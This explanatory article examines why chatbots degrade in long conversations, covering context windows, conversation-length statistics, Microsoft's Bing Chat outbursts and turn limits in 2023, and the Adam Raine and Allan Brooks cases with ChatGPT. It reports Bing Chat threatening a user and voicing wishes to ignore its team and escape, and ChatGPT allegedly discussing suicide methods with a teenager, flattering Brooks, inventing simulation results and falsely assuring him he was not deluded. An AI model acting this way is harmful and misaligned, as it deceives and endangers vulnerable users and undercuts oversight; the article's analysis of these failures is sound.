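# Why chatbots behave worse in long conversations

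## How a chatbot handles a long conversation

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers typed messages using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most conversations with chatbots end after a few messages, but some go on for hours or months, and in these the chatbot sometimes stops behaving as its makers trained it to. Microsoft's Bing Chat became hostile towards some users in early 2023. In August 2025, OpenAI said that the safeguards in its chatbot, ChatGPT, can weaken in long exchanges, including those with suicidal users. Researchers have several explanations, all of which depend on how a model processes a conversation.

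### How a reply is made

A language model works in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. To write a reply, it starts from a stretch of text called its context, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the end. It repeats these steps until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. A chatbot's context opens with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions ("You are a travel agent's assistant. Always quote prices with tax.") and which the user usually cannot see. The user's messages and the chatbot's replies follow in order. A user message and its reply make up one turn.

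The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tells developers to send the full conversation history every time. When a user types a fortieth message, the software around the model sends the system prompt, the thirty-nine earlier turns and the new message, and the model processes all of it from the beginning. Both companies can also store the transcript on their own servers so that the developer does not have to resend it, but the model still has to process it. With one of the storage options in OpenAI's developer guide *Text generation*, the operator's instructions do not carry over from one request to the next, so the chatbot has none unless the developer sends them again.

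The model itself does not change during a chat, so the billions of numbers set in training are the same at turn 100 as at turn 1. If the chatbot behaves differently by then, the cause must be the text it is given, chance in how it picks tokens, or something the company has changed around the model. Anthropic lets developers write the chatbot's earlier replies in the transcript. Researchers can therefore give a model a recorded conversation and score only its next reply, which is called a replay test.

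Suppose a chat has a system prompt of 1,000 tokens, and each turn adds 400 tokens, 100 from the user and 300 from the chatbot. The chatbot reads 1,000 + 400 × (*n* − 1) + 100 tokens before it writes reply number *n*.

| Turn | Tokens read before the reply | Share that is system prompt | Share that is the chatbot's own earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 91% | 0% |
| 10 | 4,700 | 21% | 57% |
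| 50 | 20,700 | 5% | 71% |
| 100 | 40,700 | 2.5% | 73% |

By turn 100 the context is about 30,000 words, the length of a short book. The model processes the whole conversation again at each turn, so it has processed about 2.1 million tokens in total. The operator's instructions haven't changed, but their share of the text has fallen from about 90% to about 2.5%, and most of the text is now the model's own earlier output.

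### When the context window fills

Every model has a context window, the largest amount of text it can read at once. Anthropic lists Claude's as up to a million tokens, depending on the model. Everything counts towards the limit, including documents, images and the reply in progress. At 400 tokens a turn, a million tokens would hold about 2,500 turns, though real turns can be longer. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), a benchmark for long-term memory, uses artificial chats. Its 128,000-token chats contain an average of 144 user messages, plus replies, and its million-token chats contain an average of 1,067.

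Once a chat outgrows the context window, older text must be dropped or condensed. The simplest method is truncation, which drops the oldest text; Anthropic describes a rolling "first in, first out" system for chat apps such as its own. If a user mentioned a nut allergy only in the first message, the chatbot may suggest a dish containing nuts after that message is dropped. The alternative is to replace old turns with a summary, which may include the allergy but probably won't preserve the user's exact words and tone. Anthropic's *Compaction*, the developer guide to this method, recommends it even for chats that still fit, because "models struggle to maintain focus across the full history" as conversations grow. This remark isn't a measurement, but it does mean that Anthropic expects problems well before the window is full.

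Starting a new chat clears the transcript, but the chatbot may still keep some information from earlier chats. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT has been able to save facts about a user since April 2024. In April 2025 the company added a background process that compiles notes from past chats, and in 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around that process. The notes give the next chat a starting context, but they are selective, and OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* warns users that ChatGPT does not retain every detail. Claude saves notes by topic during a chat. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the feature is on by default for individual subscribers and free users, but it leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in.

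A new chat can begin with notes about the user instead of the old transcript. How much of an earlier problem carries over depends on what the notes contain. A note such as "Prefers vegetarian recipes" is harmless, but "Is close to a breakthrough that will overturn physics" could bring part of a deluded conversation into the new one.

### Where the chatbot's manners come from

A model trained only to predict text will continue whatever text it is given, including insults, so it needs further training to become an assistant. The usual method is to pre-train a model on a large body of text, then tune it on example conversations, and often to add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, *WildChat*, 2024). Everything after pre-training is called post-training. It teaches the chatbot to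 be polite, to refuse some requests, and to point a suicidal user to a crisis line. These trained responses, together with the filters and monitors that a company runs around the model, are its safeguards. Post-training changes the probabilities of tokens in a given context rather than giving the model rules to look up, and nothing guarantees that the change holds equally well in contexts unlike the training examples, which tend to be short. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compared two public collections and found that 95.5% of the conversations in one of them, Tulu, have a single turn. In the other, SmolTalk, 70% have several turns, but the most common length is three.

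### Three things called degradation

People use "degradation" for at least three failures in long conversations, and a chatbot can show any one of them without the others.

The most obvious way chatbots get worse in long conversations is that they do tasks less well. Suppose a couple plans their wedding with a chatbot over sixty turns. At turn 12 they say they expect 80 guests, and at turn 30 they correct this to 65, but at turn 60 the chatbot calculates the cost of dinner for 80. It is still courteous, still quotes prices with tax as the operator told it to, and would still refuse anything it refused at the start.

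A chatbot can forget an instruction without the rest of its behavior getting worse. For example, a language school's system prompt tells its chatbot to answer only in French, but one pupil keeps writing in English, and by turn 40 the chatbot is writing in English too. It still explains the subjunctive as well as before, and it would still give a crisis line number if the pupil mentioned self-harm.

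A chatbot can also lose its safeguards or character. For example, a man says at turn 3 that he has stopped taking his heart tablets, and the chatbot urges him to call his doctor. At turn 120, after much talk about trusting one's own body, he says it again and the chatbot congratulates him. This second reply gets the drug's name and dose right and stays within the operator's 100-word limit, so it would get full marks on a test of recall or instruction-following.

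These categories overlap when an operator writes the character into the system prompt. A chatbot told to be a stern tutor that becomes chummy has both dropped an instruction and changed character. The distinction still matters, because an experiment on arithmetic in long chats is direct evidence about the wedding dinner but only indirect evidence about the heart tablets. Much of the research uses tasks with a right answer because they are the easiest to score, while the public worries mostly about cases like the man's.

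### How long real conversations are

"Long" is also a loose word, since it can refer to turns, tokens or days of contact. Someone who pastes in a 300-page contract and asks one question has a conversation of one turn and well over 100,000 tokens, while saying good morning to a companion app every day for a year takes 365 turns but perhaps only 15,000 tokens. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users and found that the average conversation had only 6.0 turns but lasted 16.6 hours, which is consistent with some people leaving a chat open and coming back to it. Even when contact is long, the past may not matter much. Among the ten companion-app users in *RealCompanion* (2026), only 3.4% of messages depended on anything said earlier.

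By the count of turns, most conversations are very short. Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for permission to publish the chats. In this collection, WildChat, the average is 2.52 turns, about 59% of conversations stop after one, and 3.7% go beyond ten. (Some studies count each message as a turn, so *ThoughtTrace* (2026) gives WildChat a median of two "turns", meaning one question and one answer.)

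Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) warn in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* that WildChat's users are not typical, and Anthropic (2026) found that WildChat leans more towards casual and creative use than the traffic on Claude does. But company data show similar conversation lengths. Hicke and Tomlinson's sample from Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 holds 796,838 messages in 175,061 conversations, or a little over two turns each, although the number of user messages per conversation grew by about half during the six months they studied. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports a median of three user messages in one company's customer-service chats, with ten at the 95th percentile.

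Average conversation lengths hide the few conversations that are very long. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared by public link. The median is two turns and the mean 4.62, with outliers in the hundreds. For Google's chatbot, Gemini, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) finds a median of three turns and a mean of 11.2 in the part of ShareChat that it analyses. Users chose what to share, so the sample isn't random, but other datasets are also skewed. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, the standard deviation is 17.8 turns, three times the mean. The skew is even greater for companion apps. In the 47 dialogues that users of the app Replika donated for *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), the median is 30 turns and the mean 564, so a handful of people wrote most of the text.

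Nobody outside the companies can say precisely how rare very long conversations are. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which began from about 4.5 million chats, calls those with 50 or more user messages "not the norm" but gives no percentage. It also reports that longer counselling or coaching chats occasionally turn into companionship. Researchers have sometimes excluded long conversations from their data. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) found chats of more than 700 messages, attributed them to users who never opened a new chat, and removed 8,412 unusually long records out of some 88,000 as outliers. This makes sense for describing ordinary users, but it discards the conversations where failures are most likely. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), some of the people who reported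 harm from chatbots had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

A small share of conversations can also involve many people. Yan and colleagues put the number of people using ChatGPT each week in mid-2025 at more than 700 million. No one has published the rate of very long conversations, but if we assume for illustration that one user in ten thousand had one in a given week, that would be 70,000 people.

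There are four competing explanations for why chatbots behave worse in long conversations. One is that developers trained and tested their models mostly on short conversations, so the models are unprepared for long ones. Another is that the operator's instructions influence the model less as more text follows them. Some researchers argue that the model drifts out of the assistant character that post-training gave it. Others argue that the user and chatbot each adopt and strengthen what the other has written, including false beliefs. Length itself may cause little of the problem, because people who talk to a chatbot for hundreds of turns differ from people who ask it one question, and they talk about different things.

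## Bing Chat in February 2023 and Microsoft's limits on conversation length

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot called Bing Chat. People had to join a waitlist for full access, and Microsoft (2023) planned to extend the preview to millions of people in the following weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released to the public. Bing Chat's developers had code-named it Sydney, and users soon got it to reveal the name.

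According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the company's safety work last updated that April, Bing Chat's context included the system prompt, the recent conversation and the top results of a web search. Those results could include news stories about Bing Chat itself.

### The hostile sessions

Strange conversations began to appear online within days. *Bing* (Willison, 2023), a blog post that collected early examples, quotes an argument between the chatbot and a Reddit user on 12 February. The user asked where the new Avatar film, released in December 2022, was showing. Bing Chat replied that the film was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. When asked for the current date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, it changed its answer to 12 February 2022 and stuck to that. The user said their phone showed 2023,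 and Bing Chat suggested that the phone might have a virus.

Willison quotes twelve of the user's messages. Bing Chat first openly rebuked the user in its reply to the eighth ("You are wasting my time and yours"). By the twelfth, it was demanding an apology, and a button under its message read "I admit that I was wrong". Willison thought it unlikely that the user had faked the screenshots, because they resembled so many other reports.

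The argument began with a factual mistake that the chatbot had made by the second message, so the length of the chat cannot explain the mistake. The chatbot became hostile later, though the user had done little to provoke it beyond repeating the correct year. A more sycophantic chatbot would have served this user better, because it would have given in. One plausible reason Bing Chat didn't give in is that a language model tends to continue the text it is given, and each new reply followed several in which it had insisted the year was 2022.

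Reporters had similar experiences. When Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press tried Bing Chat, it complained about news coverage of its errors, called him ugly, short and overweight, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023).

### Kevin Roose's conversation

In the best-known session, on the evening of 14 February, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to Bing Chat for about two hours. The newspaper published the transcript, which Roose told The Ringer (2023) was about 10,000 words long. That is roughly 13,000 tokens, less than 2% of the largest context window Anthropic now lists for Claude.

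At first, Bing Chat mostly kept to its role. In the early part of the transcript, as summarised in *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (Pringle, 2023), it wrote that inappropriate requests made it "feel sad and angry", but it also described refusing to write jokes about religious or ethnic groups because they broke its rules. Roose asked which abilities it wished it had, and they discussed its limitations.

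The tone changed when Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed desires, and asked Bing Chat about its own. It answered that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, to ignore the team that ran it and to "escape the chatbox". It also listed destructive things its shadow self might do, such as hacking websites and spreading false information. Roose remembers it also saying that it wanted to steal nuclear secrets and release a deadly virus. Then it accused him of manipulating it with his questions.

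Bing Chat's behavior changed again later in the conversation. It told Roose a secret, that its name was Sydney, and then wrote that it was in love with him. When Roose replied that he was happily married, it insisted that he wasn't. Its talk of love took up about the last third of the conversation. Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. GBH reports that the chatbot gave him a detailed list of things to consider and then went back to writing about love.

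The two changes need different explanations. Roose practically asked for dark material with his question about a shadow self, and he admitted he was trying to push the system out of its comfort zone. An actor playing a robot would probably give a similar speech if asked the same question. But nobody had asked Bing Chat to break up a marriage, and it carried on after Roose had objected and tried to change the subject. By then the context held thousands of words about secret feelings and forbidden wishes, many of them written by the model itself. Researchers would now call this persona drift. The answer about rakes also shows that the model could still answer a question competently.

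### What Microsoft thought had gone wrong

Microsoft gave its explanation the next day, 15 February, in a blog post mostly about other matters, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. The company acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing Chat could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It offered two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought that the copying took a lot of prompting and that most users would never see it.

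These causes would produce different failures. A model that has lost track of the question should give muddled or irrelevant answers, however friendly the user is. If it copies the user's tone, an aggressive user could get an aggressive reply in the second turn, and a polite one could talk for hours without trouble. The post treats both as problems of long sessions, but only the confusion clearly depends on length.

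Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, put more of the responsibility on the user's line of questioning. The further a user teases the model "down a hallucinatory path", he told Roose, the further it gets from reality. Mollman (2023) reports the remark in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*, along with Scott's suggestion that the company might try limiting conversation length.

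### Whether testing could have found it

Scott also told Roose that problems like these "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, similarly told NPR, in the story that GBH carried, that Microsoft had not expected people to have hours-long conversations about personal matters. He said the bad cases were a handful out of about a million "tester previews". Microsoft repeated the argument on 21 February in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, writing that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions.

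The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* quotes Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, who told a conference that week that developers have to release a model to a million people before they discover some of its abilities. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accepted that no company can anticipate every kind of conversation, but told NPR that Microsoft had released the chatbot irresponsibly.

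"Impossible" is too strong. Roose had his conversation in one evening with no special equipment, and Microsoft could have asked a few of its testers to chat for two hours. The handful of cases Mehdi mentioned is also a poor guide to how often the chatbot misbehaved, because it presumably consists of those that users and journalists made public. Microsoft's case is stronger if the claim is only that testers would not have thought to try this, since the company had designed a search tool and was looking for the ways a search tool goes wrong.

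Microsoft had already tested Sydney with the public. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran its advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that the chatbot had been running for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Commenters quote his messages in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a LessWrong discussion. He said the team had focused on accuracy, security and what Microsoft calls responsible AI.

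But according to Fortune (2023), at least one user in India had met the same hostility months before the launch. An earlier version of Bing Chat told the user, named Gupta, that nobody would believe a complaint about it, and called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it replied that Gupta was delusional or paranoid. The LessWrong discussion includes a log from November 2022 in which the chatbot used very similar language after a user said a rival chatbot was better.

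A complaint of this kind may never have reached Parakhin. The trial is also weaker evidence than it seems, for or against him, because Microsoft changed the model during it. Parakhin said that the first version used Turing-Megatron and that the one launched in February used the best model OpenAI had produced. Microsoft could have learned little about the new model from a year without complaints about the older one.

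OpenAI may have seen the risk more clearly. The same discussion quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft in early 2023 not to rush out the technology without more training, which OpenAI said would reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses".

*The new Bing* describes a good deal of testing before the launch. Microsoft and OpenAI began trying to provoke harmful output from GPT-4 in late summer 2022, and a separate team then did the same with Bing's own chat features over many rounds. Microsoft also built an automated test. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harm, a second chatbot played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the transcripts using guidelines the experts had adjusted until its labels largely agreed with human ones. The measures named in the document cover harmful content, invented facts and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of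 its rules). A chatbot might well do fine on all of them and still declare its love for a married man. This fits Parakhin's account, since the team was testing for other things.

### Five turns per session

On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, according to *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the context "so the model won't get confused". Roose, however, remembers Microsoft first setting a maximum of about 11 replies, then cutting it to five.

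To justify the limit, Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A spokesperson had also told Prakash that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages (*Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, 2023).

Some of the figures are in messages and others are in turns. If "messages" includes the chatbot's replies, 50 messages are 25 turns, and about a tenth of conversations lasted at least seven or eight turns, which is over the new limit. If it includes only the user's messages, those conversations were twice as long.

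The limit was also much stricter than the reported problem required. Microsoft had reported trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions, but it now stopped everyone at five. This may have been sensible caution in a week of alarming headlines, though it also prevented sessions of six to fourteen questions, where Microsoft had reported no problem.

Many users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft began raising the per-chat limit within days. When it went to eight turns, it did not at first change the daily limit. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* suggested that the company might be keeping the daily limit down because its service was overloaded. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* then reported that Parakhin had confirmed a higher daily limit. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) gives the date of the second increase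 in the per-chat limit and quotes Mehdi, who credited the rise to ten turns in March to steady progress with the "quality of experience".

In mid-March 2023, Microsoft raised Bing Chat's limits (Pureinfotech, *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, 2023) to 15 chats per session and 150 per day (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*). A Microsoft vice president confirmed the next increase (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*, 2023). In June, Microsoft raised the turn limit to 30 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

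| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100, then 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

By mid-March, users could again ask 15 questions in a conversation, the length at which Microsoft had first noticed trouble, and by June they could ask 30.

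Few users seem to have wanted long conversations. In *The New Bing and Edge*, a post marking the first month, Mehdi reported more than 45 million chats in total and an average of roughly three per session. If a "chat" here means a turn, that is about 15 million sessions. The limit held the average down to some extent, because for most of that month nobody could go beyond eight turns. But in September, with the limit at 30, Parakhin wrote that "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously", and that the cap now served mainly to slow down automated programs and remind people to start a new chat when they changed the subject (Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reproduces the message). He was probably exaggerating, but long sessions may also have become rarer once the novelty had worn off and people had stopped trying to bring out the chatbot's Sydney persona.

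The official account in *The new Bing* is shorter than the explanation of 15 February. Under the heading "Limiting conversational drift", Microsoft wrote that very long sessions could produce replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or inconsistent with the intended tone, and that it had limited the number of turns to address this. The passage gives length as the only cause and omits the idea that the model copied the user's tone.

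### How well the diagnosis fits

Several of the disturbing exchanges were short. In a single message, Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published what appeared to be Bing Chat's confidential instructions, introduced himself and asked for its honest opinion of him and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. Bing Chat searched the web and found his posts. In the reply, which Willison quotes, it called him a potential threat, said its rules were more important than not harming him, and warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

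In another of Willison's examples, a user asked whether Bing Chat could remember their previous session. It claimed that it could, and then produced a blank. By its third message it was pleading for help with its lost memories, and by its fifth it was asking why it had to be Bing Search. The five-turn limit of 17 February would have just allowed that entire conversation. It would have ended the Avatar argument before the insults, but well after the chatbot got the year wrong.

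So the chatbot could behave badly even in short conversations. Length may still have made bad behaviour more likely or more extreme. Roose's conversation is the best evidence for that, since the chatbot declared its love late in the conversation and had said nothing similar near the start. But one conversation can't show whether its length or its subject was responsible. Roose spent the first part asking about hidden desires, and a two-hour conversation about an ordinary subject, such as rakes, might not have brought out the Sydney persona at all.

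The idea that the model copied its user's tone also explains only some of the behavior. It partly explains von Hagen's case, where the question was already about threats and harm, and the opening of Roose's. It does not explain the Avatar argument, in which the user assured the chatbot of good intentions and it became ruder, or the end of Roose's conversation, when he was trying to calm the exchange.

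One commenter on LessWrong blamed provocation more generally, arguing that most of the screenshots showed users needling the chatbot in ways that would upset many humans. Another replied that the same messages would get nothing like this from ChatGPT or Claude, and a third described Bing Chat turning suspicious over a harmless question about ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. The comparison with ChatGPT counts against Microsoft's diagnosis. ChatGPT had been public since the end of November 2022, so users had had far more time to provoke it and hold long conversations with it, but Willison noted that it had produced nothing like the range of alarming screenshots that came from Bing in a few days. Nobody matched the two chatbots for users, topics or conversation length, but the difference does suggest that something particular to Bing Chat mattered a great deal.

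Willison suspected that Bing Chat's training was to blame. ChatGPT had gone through extensive reinforcement learning from human feedback, and he guessed that Microsoft had relied more on written instructions, including one in von Hagen's leaked document that called for replies to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Several LessWrong commenters also thought Microsoft had skipped or rushed the human-feedback training, though they disagreed over whether the leaked instructions were genuine. Microsoft did not publish enough about the training to show whether Willison and these commenters were right. If they were, the weakness was there from the first turn, and long conversations exposed it.

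The cap's later history can't settle the question either, because Microsoft changed much else at the same time. The spokesperson who spoke to Prakash said that the company had updated the service several times before the limit took effect. Roose noticed afterwards that Bing Chat would no longer discuss its feelings, its rules or its programming. It also began to answer many questions with a stock message that it preferred not to continue the conversation, and one LessWrong commenter found that it then ignored anything further. While the limit stood at six turns, Microsoft added a setting that let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies. If Bing Chat had already been refusing to talk about itself, it would have cut Roose's conversation short when they reached the shadow self, even without a limit on turns.

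Microsoft could have isolated the effect of the cap by keeping the model and its instructions fixed, randomly assigning users different limits, and counting hostile replies at each turn. It had enough users to do this and was already raising the limit in small steps. In its posts of February 2023, Microsoft reported no rate of hostile replies at any conversation length, either before or after the cap.

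## ChatGPT's long conversations with distressed users and OpenAI's 2025 admission

Bing Chat's outbursts mostly embarrassed Microsoft. Two years later, some people, including some in serious distress, were talking to ChatGPT for far longer than Roose's two hours. Two cases are unusually well documented because the transcripts survive. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old, came to believe in May 2025 that he had made a mathematical discovery that threatened computer security worldwide. Both used GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, and both cases are now in court.

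### Adam Raine

Adam Raine was a high school student in California who began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. The fullest public account of the conversations is the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's law firm, Edelson PC. It quotes many messages, but the firm chose which ones to include, and its claims about what ChatGPT did to Adam are allegations.

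In late autumn, Adam started writing to ChatGPT about loneliness and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and dog died. In December he wrote that his anxiety sometimes got very bad and that it calmed him to know he could end his life. ChatGPT replied sympathetically, as the lawyers quote it, that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". It did not mention a crisis line or a doctor.

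The family alleges that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with Adam by January 2025, continued after he described several attempts in March, and discouraged him from turning to other people. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to, and offered the chat as the first place where someone "actually sees you". In April it offered to help him write a letter to his parents. The lawyers date this exchange to five days before his death in one passage and to the day before it in another. Adam died on 11 April, hours after a last conversation in which, the family alleges, ChatGPT answered practical questions about his plan.

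The lawyers say Adam's use rose from a few dozen "chats" a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with a peak of over 650 messages in a day, and that by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. They also say OpenAI's moderation system, a separate program that scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. By their count, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

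The flags and the total use grew by similar proportions. If a "chat" here means a message, about 1% of messages were flagged both early on (two or three in a week of about 250) and later (20 in a week of more than 2,000). The comparison is rough because the early figures come from different months, but it suggests that the flags rose mainly because Adam was writing much more, not because a larger share of each conversation was about self-harm.

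The lawyers also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. A chatbot that did exactly what OpenAI trained it to do would also have a high count, because a referral to a suicide hotline usually contains the word.

ChatGPT did refer Adam to help, as the family's own lawyers describe. In March, when he wrote that he was going to end his life that night, it answered each message with a gentle suggestion to reach out to someone, then continued the conversation. In another exchange that month, it resisted a question about a method and gave him crisis resources, but answered after he gave a harmless reason for asking. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT itself had suggested this kind of reason.

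In that exchange, the refusal lasted one turn. Months of earlier conversation may have weakened it, but Adam might have got the same answer in a new chat with no history.

The moderation system's mistakes are even harder to blame on length, because a program that scores each message separately should do as well on the ten-thousandth as on the first. The lawyers report that a photograph Adam sent in his last conversation scored 0% for self-harm risk, although ChatGPT's reply shows that the model recognised what was in it. The family's larger complaint is that OpenAI did nothing about the messages it flagged. They allege that the company could have analysed whole conversations and ended dangerous ones, but never stopped any of Adam's.

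### What the family says changed

The Raines mostly blame OpenAI's design decisions. Their lawyers say ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint* (2025), the original version of the suit, opens by blaming GPT-4o's memory, its humanlike manner and its sycophancy (its tendency to agree with and flatter the user). The amended version also blames two changes to the rules OpenAI wrote for the chatbot.

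The lawyers say ChatGPT originally had to refuse outright if a user asked about self-harm. On 8 May 2024, OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to give users a space "to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation", while not encouraging self-harm. The lawyers allege that on 12 February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked the model to "take extra care in risky situations". They say Adam's use soared after this change.

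The dates support only part of this argument. The May 2024 change came four months before Adam became a regular user, so it could explain why ChatGPT kept talking to him but not why its behaviour got worse over the months. The timing of the February change fits better, but by the family's own account ChatGPT had already discussed methods with him in January. If the new rules mattered, they would have affected every user at once, including people in their first conversation. OpenAI could test this by comparing ChatGPT's first replies to suicidal users before and after 12 February.

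Adam's months of use were also spread across thousands of chats, according to the lawyers, and GPT-4o's memory feature, which was on by default, carried notes between them. The notes allegedly recorded that Adam was 16 and that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline", so even a new chat would have kept part of the relationship. Daily message counts don't measure how long any one chat became, which matters for any explanation that depends on how much text the model is reading.

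### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its formal answer on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called Adam's death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of his chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to the filing, Adam told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

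The same day, OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It had given the transcripts to the court under seal. In December it added that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed.

OpenAI's claim about Adam's earlier risk is well supported, since the family's own complaint quotes him writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That history is relevant to what caused his death, but it is a weaker defence of ChatGPT's replies, because people with such a history most need the safeguards to work.

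The 100 referrals amount to about one for every two times Adam mentioned suicide, so the crisis response had clearly not disappeared. But the total doesn't show when the referrals came. If ChatGPT referred Adam to help almost every time in December and hardly ever in April, the safeguard weakened over time. If the rate stayed the same, the referrals continued while the refusals to discuss methods failed, which would be a different problem. OpenAI has the transcripts and could publish monthly counts without quoting them.

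### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks founded a recruiting business in Ontario and had used ChatGPT since 2023 for things like emails and recipes. The *Amended Complaint* (Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) in his suit against OpenAI states that he had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms, and it gave an ordinary, correct answer. When he later remarked that current mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

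The belief grew in small steps. Brooks had an idea that numbers might "emerge" over time instead of being fixed. ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and called it revolutionary. When Brooks wanted proof, it reported successful simulations. It then told him that the theory could crack the encryption that protects payments and private communications, and urged him to warn people. It helped him write emails, which he sent to organisations including the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. When nobody replied, ChatGPT told him that the silence showed how serious the discovery was and that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

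Brooks kept asking ChatGPT whether any of this was real. His lawyers count more than 50 such requests in four weeks. On 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only within their conversation. It said no, and as evidence it listed achievements that existed only in the conversation, such as cracking 1024-bit encryption keys. On 19 May he told it that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that he was not delusional, and gave his repeated requests for verification as one reason.

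According to his lawyers, Brooks spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, about 14 hours a day. He eventually described the discoveries to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him the chance they were true was "approaching 0%". He asked Gemini and other chatbots for more feedback and came to see that the theory was false.

Gemini was a different model from ChatGPT, and it had not processed the earlier conversation. Either difference could explain why its answer was more sceptical, so the answer doesn't prove that a fresh conversation solves the problem. Brooks could have helped to separate the two explanations by giving the same description to ChatGPT in a new chat with its memory turned off.

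Researchers call a conversation like this a delusional spiral, because the user and the chatbot build on each other's messages in ways that strengthen a false belief. Brooks's is one of the longest that anyone has studied in detail. Kashmir Hill profiled him in The New York Times in August 2025 and put him in touch with Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. With Brooks's permission, Adler analysed the transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). They run to over a million words, or roughly 1.3 million tokens, which is more than the largest context window Anthropic now lists for Claude can hold.

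Adler found that the delusions went well beyond mathematics. ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield.

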